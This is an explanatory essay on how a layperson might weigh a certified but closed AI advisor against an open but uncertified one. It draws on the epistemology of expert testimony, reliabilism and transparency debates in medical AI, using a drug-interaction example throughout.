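# How laypeople should weigh certified but opaque AI advisors against inspectable but uncertified ones

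## The choice between a certified closed advisor and an open uncertified one

People now ask AI systems about medicine, money and law, but few can judge the systems themselves. They rely instead on signals such as certification by an outside body, or openness, which lets outsiders download the system or read its test results and look for faults. Often a system has only one of the two. A company can hold a certificate for a product that the public may not examine, while a rival publishes everything but has never sought certification. How laypeople should weigh these signals is partly a question for the philosophy of testimony, which studies when people may believe what others tell them, and partly an empirical question about how well each signal tracks quality.

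The example used throughout is a patient who takes a tablet every day and whose doctor has just prescribed a second. She wants to know whether the two are safe together, but the pharmacy is closed for the evening. Advisor A is certified but closed, meaning that the company behind it keeps its test results and its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its answers) private. Advisor B is uncertified, but its developer has put the weights online and published the test results. She can't interpret either the weights or the results. She has to choose which advisor to ask and how far to act on the reply.

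Consulting neither advisor is no longer clearly the prudent choice. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The cases were simulated, the physicians worked alone, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in 2025, many of whom ask it about their health, and the evidence from this everyday use is less reassuring. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*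 (2026) examined real conversations from four countries in the Global South and found that ChatGPT's answers did not become safer as OpenAI upgraded the models. Most people asking could not have told a safe answer from an unsafe one.

### Terms

A layperson here is someone who uses an advisor's answers but cannot judge the system that produced them. A cardiologist can be a layperson and still catch a bad answer about heart drugs. A patient is worse off because she can check neither the system nor the answer.

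An opaque advisor is an AI system whose weights, data and test results outsiders cannot examine. An inspectable advisor, such as Advisor B, is one whose weights, code, documentation or test results outsiders can examine, even if nobody has.

A certificate, which users see as a certification label, is a third-party certifier's statement that a system met stated criteria when the certifier checked it. Its usefulness depends largely on its scope, meaning which version, use and properties it covers. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* reports that the company's processes for health AI have ISO/IEC 42001 certification. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not whether a given answer about tablets is correct. Advisor A could have an honest certificate of this kind, and the patient would learn almost nothing from it about her question. A certificate for last spring's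 version is similarly limited if the company has since replaced the model.

A certificate is also not a proof. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, contrast certification with formal verification, in which a program proves mathematically that a system has some property for every possible input. Their example is an automated investment advisor that provably never recommends a risky portfolio to a customer who has said they are averse to risk. Such a proof requires someone to write the property as a formula, which would be very hard for "gives correct advice about drug combinations". For the patient's question, a certificate will therefore usually rest on tests, which cover only the cases that somebody tried.

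Trust is an attitude and is easily confused with reliance, which is the behaviour of following advice. Tausch and colleagues define trust, following the human-factors researchers Lee and See, as the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when one is uncertain and exposed to its errors. The patient may say she trusts Advisor A and still call the pharmacist before taking anything. Or she may distrust both advisors and follow one because nobody else is awake. Experiments on certification labels therefore need to record what people do as well as what they report feeling.

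Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation researchers call following advice too readily "misuse" and refusing good help "disuse". A signal that makes people trust every advisor more will reduce disuse but increase misuse. To improve reliance, a signal has to raise trust in good advisors more than in bad ones.

The last term, credence good, comes from economics and means a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, a client often cannot tell whether a lawyer's advice was sound. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gives medical, legal and financial services as standard examples. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, extends the idea to AI, arguing that people who use a language model as a main source of expert knowledge cannot adequately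 evaluate its expertise.

The tablets example shows why experience does not fix this. If the advisor wrongly warns the patient off the drug, she goes without a useful treatment and never learns that it was safe. If it wrongly reassures her, she may feel nothing for months, or feel dizzy and blame the heat. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that users often cannot verify an AI system's quality either before or after they use it.

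### What can be open

"Open" covers three different things, and arguments about openness go wrong when they slide between them.

The system itself can be open, meaning that anyone can obtain its weights or code. Hardly anyone learns much by reading weights, which are enormous lists of numbers, but a competent outsider can run the system privately, on any question, without the developer's permission.

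Openness can mean that an advisor's documentation and test results are public. Advisor B's developer might, for example, report a score on *RxSafeBench* (2025), which tests language models on medication safety. The test simulates a consultation and has the model choose between a drug unrelated to the symptoms, a drug that treats the symptoms but is contraindicated or interacts with another medicine, and a drug that suits the patient's whole situation. This is close to the patient's own question. To use the score, she would have to know that the dangerous mistake is choosing the effective but unsafe drug, what score counts as good, and whether skill at multiple choice carries over to conversation. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, has doubts about the last point. He says of such exams in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like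 a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

Finally, the advisor can show its reasons for a particular answer. This is the only kind of openness the patient can use without help, and the advisor itself produces it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to see an AI system as their intellectual superior and defer to it, which is different from checking it.

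Developers can combine these kinds of openness in any way. A company may publish a model's test results but never release its weights, or release the weights with almost no documentation. Advisor A, whose system and record are both closed, can still give a page of reasons with every answer.

### Goldman's novice

The patient's difficulty is much older than AI. Plato's *Charmides* asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the modern version, in which a novice faces two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. A fellow expert could compare their claims with her own knowledge of the field, but the novice has no opinions about it, or none he trusts enough to use. Goldman asks whether the novice can have good reason to believe one of them over the other while remaining a novice.

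The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman replies that Hardwig overlooks a second set of reasons. A novice usually cannot assess an expert's reasons for her conclusion, but he may have his own reasons for thinking that she has good ones, or better ones than her rival. Any signal the patient has about her two advisors can help her only by giving her reasons of this second kind.

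Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, think the problem carries over to machines, even though a machine may not hold beliefs or understand anything. They think an AI system can be a legitimate source without understanding the truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. The patient's situation still differs from that of Goldman's novice in a way that matters, because she may have to choose her advisor before hearing any answers, whereas the novice has already heard two conflicting ones.

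Goldman lists five sources of evidence for the novice. Each has a counterpart among the signals about an AI advisor.

| Goldman's source | Signal about an AI advisor | In the patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the experts give | The reasons shown with an answer | Both advisors can supply them |
| Agreement of other experts | The same answer from another advisor or a doctor | She can put her question to both |
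| Appraisal by "meta-experts", including credentials | A certificate; a practitioner's recommendation; the findings of outside examiners | A has a certificate; outsiders are free to examine B |
| Interests and biases | Who sells the advisor, who paid the certifier, who ran the tests | She can sometimes find out |
| Track record | Test results and the fate of past answers | B's developer has published results; A's has not |

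The table has no row for public weights because they give a lay patient no evidence directly. They help her only if somebody competent examines them and the findings reach her, which is what "delegated inspection" means here. Their value to her therefore depends on other people's diligence, as does the value of the certificate.

Arguments help a novice less than one might expect, because expert arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot establish. If Advisor B explains that both drugs depend on the same liver enzyme, the patient may understand this but be unable to assess it. She might do better by watching two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some sign of superior knowledge. Goldman is wary of relying on quickness and polish, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both.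 Language models also answer quickly and fluently, whether or not they are right.

Agreement has a precise condition attached. Let H be the claim that the tablets are safe together, and let X and Y stand for the two advisors each answering "safe". The weight of X's answer alone is

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H),

the probability of that answer if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Hearing Y as well multiplies this by

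P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not-H).

If Y simply copies X, it agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the second answer adds nothing. The same holds if Y agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X's correct answers than with its mistakes. Suppose X answers "safe" for 90% of safe pairs of drugs and 30% of dangerous ones, which makes that answer three times as likely for a safe pair. If Y has the same record and judges independently, two "safe" answers are nine times as likely for a safe pair. If Y instead repeats 95% of X's correct "safe" answers and 80% of its wrong ones, they are only about 3.6 times as likely. Two advisors that learned from much the same text could easily overlap this much, and the patient couldn't tell. Coady's *When experts disagree* accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but disputes the general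 principle, arguing that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too. An authority certifies trainees who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental, so any errors in the authority's views carry over to the credential. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, where credentials are common but, according to Dawes, the expertise behind them is in serious doubt.

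Evidence about interests is often the easiest for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This is a reason for caution about both advisors, because Advisor A's developer may be paying the certifier, and Advisor B's developer may have chosen which of its tests to publish.

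Goldman suggests that an advisor's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. Novices can sometimes judge past answers without expert knowledge, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. Few people can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will know, and can give credit to whoever predicted it. Advice about drug interactions is seldom so easy to check. A patient sees only her own outcome and cannot be sure what caused it, so establishing a track record requires someone to follow thousands of patients and record what happens to them.

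The patient need not do this for every advisor. Goldman argues that once a novice has good evidence that a few experts are reliable, he can use them to evaluate others. A certifier could earn trust in the same way. If the systems it approved later made fewer harmful errors than the ones it rejected, the patient would have reason to rely on its label without understanding any of its tests. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed" because novices can rarely get such records.

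*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes a related requirement from the philosopher Edward Craig. A good informant must be competent and must show some sign of competence that the inquirer can detect and use. The patient can easily see Advisor A's label, but she does not know how closely it correlates with competence. Advisor B's test results may correlate with competence very closely, but she cannot interpret them.

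## The view that tested performance matters more than openness

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for tested performance, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They kept prescribing both drugs because patients got better. London argues that such cases are routine because medicine knows so little about the causes of disease, and that an opaque AI system is therefore less foreign to medicine than its critics suppose. On this view, a patient choosing between two AI advisors should care most about how often each is right.

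Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the subject and found two camps and no trend towards agreement. London is the leading figure in the camp they call reliabilist. McCoy and colleagues, also in this camp, cite paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery as further treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. In *Believing in black boxes* (2022), they value explanations only as a means to ends such as performance and trust.

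Explanations can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later showed that this was false. McCoy and colleagues cite drugs that doctors gave after heart attacks to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but that increased those deaths. An advisor that gave the reasons for either treatment would have sounded convincing. The patient should therefore be cautious about the reasons that either advisor can give for its answer.

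Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes the reliabilist case as a consistency argument, because it would hold AI to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, find the comparison with drugs misguided. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the operator has to understand how such a machine can fail. They add that doctors' tolerance of unexplained drugs may be a problem to fix rather than copy. That is a fair reply to an argument from custom alone, but London also cites the mastectomy trials, in which testing corrected a theory that doctors found persuasive. Cinà and colleagues accept the authority of trials and say that developers can both test a system and explain it, but the patient has no advisor that is both tested and explained.

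Blackman and Veerapen, who mostly side with the reliabilists, add a mathematical argument. Explainable algorithms (E) are a subset of all algorithms (F), so the best of them can at most equal the best overall:

max accuracy in E ≤ max accuracy in F.

This is true but of little use to the patient, who is choosing between two existing products. Blackman and Veerapen concede that a particular explainable algorithm may outperform a particular unexplainable one. Publishing Advisor B's weights also doesn't make it explainable, since it may be a very large neural network that its developers cannot interpret.

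More recent defences focus less on the comparison with drugs and more on the harm that explanations can do. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) warns that doctors tend to read an explanation as a statement of causes. They may then trust a model because it confirms what they already thought, or dismiss a good one because it does not. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) adds that most explanations of black boxes come from a second, simpler model, built afterwards to rationalise the first model's prediction.

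### Computational reliabilism

London's examples show that people do rely on things they don't understand. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to show why such reliance can be justified.

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency only moves the opacity somewhere else. Suppose a program classifies moles as cancerous or harmless, and engineers build a second program that explains the first one's classifications with a heat map. The doctor can't tell from the heat map whether it shows what the classifier really did, because the second program may have left out a variable that mattered. To rule this out, someone would have to make the second program transparent too, which raises the same problem again. This regress argument works well against explanations that a separate program generates, but less well against a model simple enough for people to read directly.

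Their own account is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek had developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It adapts Goldman's theory, separate from his work on novices, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For an AI system, the process is the algorithm, which is reliable if its results are trustworthy most of the time. A doctor is justified in believing a result because a reliable algorithm produced it.

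The formal version compares a reliable system with a lucky one. Let T₁ mean that a system's first set of results was trustworthy, and T₂ that the next set will be. Then

P(T₂ | T₁, reliable process) > P(T₂ | T₁, unreliable process and luck).

Two advisors could each answer ten questions about drug pairs correctly, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. Their records would be identical, but only the reliable advisor would give the patient a reason to expect a correct eleventh answer.

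Someone still has to find out which advisor is the lucky one. Durán and Jongsma take four "reliability indicators" from the earlier work:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations: programmers keep the methods that have worked and drop those that have failed.
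- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the system and its results.

Their example is a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff who cannot follow the calculation may still believe a dose is right, because these indicators support the system's reliability. Durán later compares this with trust in a microscope, which rests on the laws of optics, the user's training and a scientific community that can accept or reject the user's observations.

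Durán and Jongsma also say that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that this is in tension with the claim that a doctor can do without transparency. Durán and Jongsma's account is easier to defend if transparency is just one indicator of reliability among others, useful where available.

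The first limit for the patient is that "most of the time" is a low standard. It would include an advisor that is right about 60% of drug pairs, and nobody should take tablets on that basis. Somebody has to set a stricter threshold and decide how much worse it is to miss a dangerous interaction than to raise a false alarm. Durán and Jongsma themselves stress a second limit, that a justified belief does not settle what to do. If a reliable algorithm indicates that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis, some doctors will start antibiotics at once and others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Similarly, the patient may be justified in believing that her tablets are probably safe together and still prefer to wait until the pharmacy opens.

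### Unusual patients and hidden flaws

An advisor can be accurate overall but much less accurate for some groups of people. Suppose Advisor A answers 97% of all questions correctly, but only 60% of those from people with severe kidney disease, who ask 2% of the questions. In a test of 1,000 representative questions, only about eight of its roughly 30 errors would involve kidney disease. A certifier who looked only at the total could easily approve it. The advisor would then be labeled "97% accurate", though a patient with severe kidney disease would have a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer.

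*Stop comparing spells* (2026) describes the same difficulty on a hospital ward. Software gives a 73% probability of sepsis for a patient who looks well. Whether to escalate care depends on why the software flagged this patient. The flag may reflect an early sign of deterioration or a quirk of the training data.

Reliabilists have two replies. Blackman and Veerapen say that a doctor can compare the patient with the people in the training data, as doctors already do when a patient differs from the subjects of a drug trial. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept Grote's suggestion that uncertainty quantification could serve as a further indicator. This means estimating how uncertain the system's output is, so that the system can warn a user when a case is unlike those in its training data.

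A doctor who has the documentation can compare a patient with the people in an advisor's training data. Advisor A's data are private, so this comparison is impossible unless the certificate states whom the certifier tested the advisor on. A line such as "not tested for people with kidney disease" would be one of the few technical facts a lay patient could use unaided. Uncertainty estimates would help her without any documentation, but only if someone has checked that the advisor is less certain when it is more often wrong. Neither method helps with a group that nobody thought to examine. Openness does not obviously help there either, since, as Blackman and Veerapen observe, a rational-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

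Testing can also miss flaws because they are rare. If an advisor makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 1,000 questions, a test of 500 questions has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of missing it. The certifier would need roughly 3,000 questions to bring that down to 5%. An advisor that answers a million such questions would make the mistake about 1,000 times.

In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán returns to hidden flaws with the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software bugs that inadequate testing had missed. Durán argues that the thin validation, cryptic error messages and lack of backup safety mechanisms all indicated that the software was unreliable. That is right, but an outsider who knew only that the machine had passed its tests would not have seen any of these signs.

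The same chapter discusses a harder example, a system that passed tests that looked sound. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on over 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. To check that the network had not simply memorised the photographs, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. Durán nevertheless denies that anyone is justified in believing its verdicts, because the network has no connection with what is known about crime, which depends on laws and social circumstances rather than facial features.

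Durán therefore no longer treats accuracy as enough. The 2025 account divides the indicators into three types, which are technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by scientific and other communities. This addresses the problem of the face classifier. It also weakens the case for Advisor A, because a certificate that reports a test score covers only technical performance. A company that keeps its data and results private also makes scrutiny by outsiders much harder.

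London gives a different reply to the worry about hidden flaws, using the example of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals treat them aggressively, so fewer of them die. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. London argues that the model was accurate about the risk of death under normal care, and that the error would be using it to allocate care. The remedy is to use each system only for the task on which it was tested, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This reply succeeds, but it means that a test is of very little use without an exact statement of what was tested.

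### From the test to the certificate

The patient sees only a label showing that someone tested Advisor A and that it passed. Relying on that label requires more trust than the comparison with aspirin suggests, because researchers can read a drug's trials even if nobody knows how the drug works.

Durán and Jongsma borrow a distinction from the researcher Jenna Burrell. An algorithm may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because people lack the technical skill to understand it, or because machine learning is too complex for anyone to follow. Their argument concerns only the third kind of opacity, but Advisor A is closed mainly because of secrecy. Under computational reliabilism, a company need not explain what nobody can explain, but it has no excuse for withholding its test results. The case for Advisor A therefore depends on a certifier who has seen what the company withholds from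 the public.

Reliabilism is also an externalist theory. In Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not she has any evidence of its reliability. So if either Advisor A or Advisor B is reliable, the patient is justified in believing it, even without a label. That may be a good account of justification, but it doesn't help her choose between them; for that she needs a sign of reliability. The obvious extension of the theory is to ask whether the certifier is also reliable, passing good advisors and failing bad ones. Four conditions must hold for the certifier's report to justify her in believing an advisor.

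To be relevant, the test must measure whether the advisor gives correct advice about drug combinations to people who ask in their own words. A management audit does not measure this, and a multiple-choice exam measures it only in part. The pass mark also matters, because a label usually shows only whether the advisor passed.

The certifier must be independent, meaning it should not lose money by failing an applicant and should choose its own test questions. Durán notes that developers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting the data and tuning the system to them. A company that supplied the test questions could do this without the certifier noticing. The evidence on how real certifiers behave is mixed.

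**The version in use must be the one that was certified.** Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works as it always has, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. A model can also go out of date without changing. They imagine one that correctly learns to expect severe cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory shuts down and the extra risk disappears, but the model may still overrate the seriousness of cancers there, leading some patients to have unnecessary surgery. In the patient's case, a new drug might reach the market after certification.

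Durán answers that reliability is always provisional and that a system that keeps failing no longer counts as reliable. This works only if somebody notices the failures. A patient who has had an unnecessary operation looks like one whom surgery has cured, and Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. A reliabilist can accept this, since a randomised trial is a test, and London already asks for such trials before deployment and audits afterwards. The objection therefore defeats a certificate that a company obtains once and displays indefinitely, but not reliabilism itself. A useful certificate needs a version number and an expiry date, and the certifier needs the right to test the system again. The patient also has to trust that the closed system answering her is the certified version.

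**The conditions of use must match those of the test.** IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán infers that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. Blackman and Veerapen quote the case of an AI system for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

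The most important difference in use is whether a doctor checks the advisor's answers before they reach the patient. Durán and Jongsma want a doctor to assess every recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen defend black boxes only on that condition, and they find the arguments against autonomous ones compelling. A patient at home has no doctor to catch a bad answer. She can learn little about how safe Advisor A is to use on her own from a test of how well doctors perform with its help.

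If the patient were 90% confident of each of these four conditions, and they were statistically independent, she could be only about 66% (0.9⁴) confident that all of them held. She can read the scope herself if the certifier publishes it, but she has to trust the certifier about its independence and the company about the version.

She can rely on Advisor B's published results only if they meet the same conditions. They fail the independence condition because the developer ran the tests and chose which to publish. She would also have to interpret the score herself, which a competent certifier does for her. But anyone with the skill can download the exact version the developer tested and rerun the tests.

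## The view that being open to inspection matters more than a certificate

A patient who prefers Advisor B trusts someone among the many people able to examine it, rather than a certifier, to have noticed any serious fault and spoken up. Two better-known defences of openness, which concern models that people can read and doctors who read them, support Advisor B only in part.

### Models that people can read

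The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* against using a black box for a serious decision when a model that people can read does equally well. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Rudin compares it with three rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if someone is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. They were about as accurate as COMPAS. According to its documentation, people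 could understand COMPAS if the owner released it, so the secrecy protects a business without making the predictions more accurate.

Secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but Rudin suspects that many of them don't know COMPAS omits it. Staff also enter the factors by hand. If each of 130 entries independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) would contain an error.

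Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data that come as meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms were within 1% of each other in accuracy on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results and using them to find and correct errors in the data. Blackman and Veerapen's inequality concerns the best possible models, but developers have only the ones they managed to build, and can improve those more easily if they can see the mistakes.

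The patient's question is partly of this type. Any pharmacist could read a table of known interactions, adjusted for age and kidney function. If the table performed as well as Advisor A on questions like hers, Rudin's rule would favour the table. The rule gives Advisor B less support, since public weights do not make a large model readable.

Rudin's point about incentives applies better here. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air "good" while other models rated it dangerous and people reported ash on their cars. Rudin expects that outsiders will never learn what went wrong. She argues that companies that sell predictions do not suffer the consequences when a particular prediction is wrong, and she compares them with the credit rating agencies whose ratings of mortgages contributed to the 2008 financial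 crisis. Those agencies were a kind of certifier, so the comparison counts against Advisor A's label as well as its secrecy.

### Accuracy in use

London, the leading defender of tested performance, called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy can also be lethal, because an accurate system helps patients only if people use it well, and people tend to use opaque systems badly. Doctors who have seen an algorithm make even a minor mistake may keep rejecting its advice when following it would be better overall, and they are more likely to do so if they find the algorithm opaque.

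The size of this effect could matter more than a few points of accuracy. For example, if an opaque system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and doctors follow it 60% of the time, they act on 57 correct recommendations and three wrong ones. If a readable system is right in 90 cases and doctors follow it 90% of the time, they act on 81 correct recommendations and nine wrong ones. The readable system is better only if the 24 extra correct recommendations outweigh the six extra wrong ones, or if being able to read it helps doctors reject the wrong ones.

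Hatherley and colleagues' case is most persuasive on this last possibility, but it depends on a user who is competent to check the AI's output. They cite a pathologist who did not need an AI system to be very accurate, because it only pointed out suspicious regions for the pathologist to examine. A patient at home can't do this. They also report that citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields, and they accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits. For the patient, their case supports only a general caution about test scores, since neither Advisor A's higher score nor Advisor B's score would show that people who consult that advisor end up safer.

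### Delegated inspection

The argument that suits her best is that other people can inspect Advisor B for her, even if she reads nothing herself. Because it is open, a hospital pharmacist can test it on that hospital's patients, a university group can look for errors about kidney disease, and a rival company can look for flaws that would embarrass its developer. They don't need the developer's permission or agreement on what to test, and they can publish their findings without showing the developer first.

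Outsiders can test Advisor A too, by questioning it as any customer would. But the company can change the system between tests or close a tester's account, and nobody outside can trace an error to its cause. Rudin's account of COMPAS shows how this leaves disputes unresolved. ProPublica journalists built a simple model that used race to approximate COMPAS's predictions, and they accused COMPAS of using race too. Rudin thinks the inference was mistaken, since the real formula may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Anyone could have settled the question if the formula had been public, so openness also protects a developer from critics who are wrong.

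Having many examiners matters because they look for different things and a company can't easily win all of them over. The philosopher Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, describes how regulators come to share the interests of the firms they oversee, often because they expect to retire to well-paid jobs there. A certifier paid by its applicants faces a similar temptation.

A rough calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose Advisor B has a serious flaw, and each of *n* independent examiners has a 20% chance of finding and publishing it. The chance that at least one does is

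1 − 0.8ⁿ,

which is 89% for ten examiners, 36% for two and zero if nobody looks. Suppose that a single, more thorough certifier would catch the same flaw 60% of the time. Ten examiners find more than the certifier does, but a certifier's refusal reaches the patient automatically, as a missing label, whereas she may never hear what the examiners found. If she hears of it half the time, her protection falls to about 45%. The certifier's falls to the same figure if there is a one-in-four chance that the company has captured it. So the choice between them depends largely on how well bad news travels and how likely capture is. The examiners' figure also assumes that they work independently. Ten groups that run the same public test will all miss whatever that test leaves out.

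The patient still has to trust the examiners. Nguyen points out that appointing experts to watch other experts only moves the question of trust up a level, and offers a partial answer borrowed from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Most people cannot judge theoretical physicists, but they can see that bridges stay up, so they have reason to trust engineers. Engineers trust materials scientists, who trust applied physicists, and so on to the theorists. Each group knows enough about the next group's field to recognise competence in it. The patient would need such a chain from somebody she can judge to somebody who has tested Advisor B. Nguyen admits that people at the near end of the chain remain profoundly vulnerable.

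How much examiners can check also depends on what the developer has released. In the lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source ones, which come with their training data and code. Open-weight models are more common among the strongest. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it had little reason to exaggerate this. Without the data, an examiner can measure how often Advisor B is wrong but cannot check whether its training data included the questions its developer used to test it.

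### Who has to be able to understand it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long doubted that transparency produces trust worth having. Her 2017 briefing with Bardrick, *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, describes transparency as merely putting content in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess it. She thinks institutions should aim for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust rather than more trust. Bernard Madoff's clients, who lost billions to his fraud, trusted him too much. To place trust well, people have to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, which they cannot do unless someone communicates with them.

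The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, applied a similar standard, called "intelligent openness", to research data. Collins (2012), in *An intelligently open enterprise*, summarises it as requiring data to be accessible, intelligible, assessable and reusable. Merely releasing large amounts of information usually fails to meet these criteria, and preparing data properly costs 1% to 10% of research funding. The Royal Society (2014) considers data "assessable" when others can judge how reliable the data are and how competent the people who produced them were.

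A release can meet O'Neill's standard for pharmacologists without meeting it for the patient. When pharmacologists inspect an advisor on her behalf, they are the ones who must be able to assess the release, so the developer should give them the weights, the test questions and a full description of how it ran the tests. Someone should then give the patient a sentence she can use, such as "a hospital group tested this version on 2,000 drug pairs, and it missed one dangerous pair in 30". Advisor A also fails O'Neill's standard, because its label has no readable statement of its scope and the patient cannot assess it.

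O'Neill worried that people who must explain themselves in public will distort the truth. Nguyen builds on this, arguing that they may also change how they work. Experts often act for reasons that only other experts can appreciate, as when a paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is ill. If they must always justify themselves to outsiders, they may avoid anything they cannot explain simply, and may eventually pursue whatever outsiders can measure. For years Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, relied heavily on how little each charity spent on its own running costs. Donors could understand this measure, but charities competing for good ratings cut staff past the point at which they could work effectively.

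The same danger exists with AI advisors. If patients chose between advisors by a published drug-safety score, developers would train for the score. If patients preferred advisors whose reasons they could follow, developers might end up training advisors to give reasons that sound good to patients. Rudin takes the opposite view of such pressure. If a measure tracks quality accurately, a company has to improve its product to score well, just as a sensible credit score would reward people for becoming more creditworthy. Both views can be right, because the outcome depends on the measure. For instance, a developer could raise an advisor's score on a multiple-choice drug test without making it much safer in conversation. Developers could train for a certificate's pass mark in the same way, so Nguyen's objection does not favour Advisor A.

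Nguyen's argument does not count much against delegated inspection either. It is aimed mainly at openness to the general public, and Nguyen accepts that openness to other experts distorts experts' work less. Nguyen also allows that some cases justify heavy scrutiny, including COMPAS, because a failure would be so costly and because specialists in machine learning are not specialists in fairness. Machine learning specialists are not usually specialists in pharmacology either. For a patient who will never inspect her advisor, Nguyen's argument is a reason not to demand that developers make everything simple enough for her, since she would get a worse advisor and still not examine it.

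One exception is the balance an advisor has to strike between false alarms and missed dangers. Nguyen treats patients as the experts on their own values, so a patient can judge that balance better than the developer can, and the developer should describe it in words the patient can understand.

### Openness that nobody uses

This argument assumes that someone inspects the advisor. Security flaws have gone unnoticed for years in open code, and the same could happen to an AI advisor that few specialists have heard of. In the calculation above, an advisor that nobody has examined gives the patient no protection. If no problems have been reported, she also can't tell whether ten groups looked and found nothing or no group looked.

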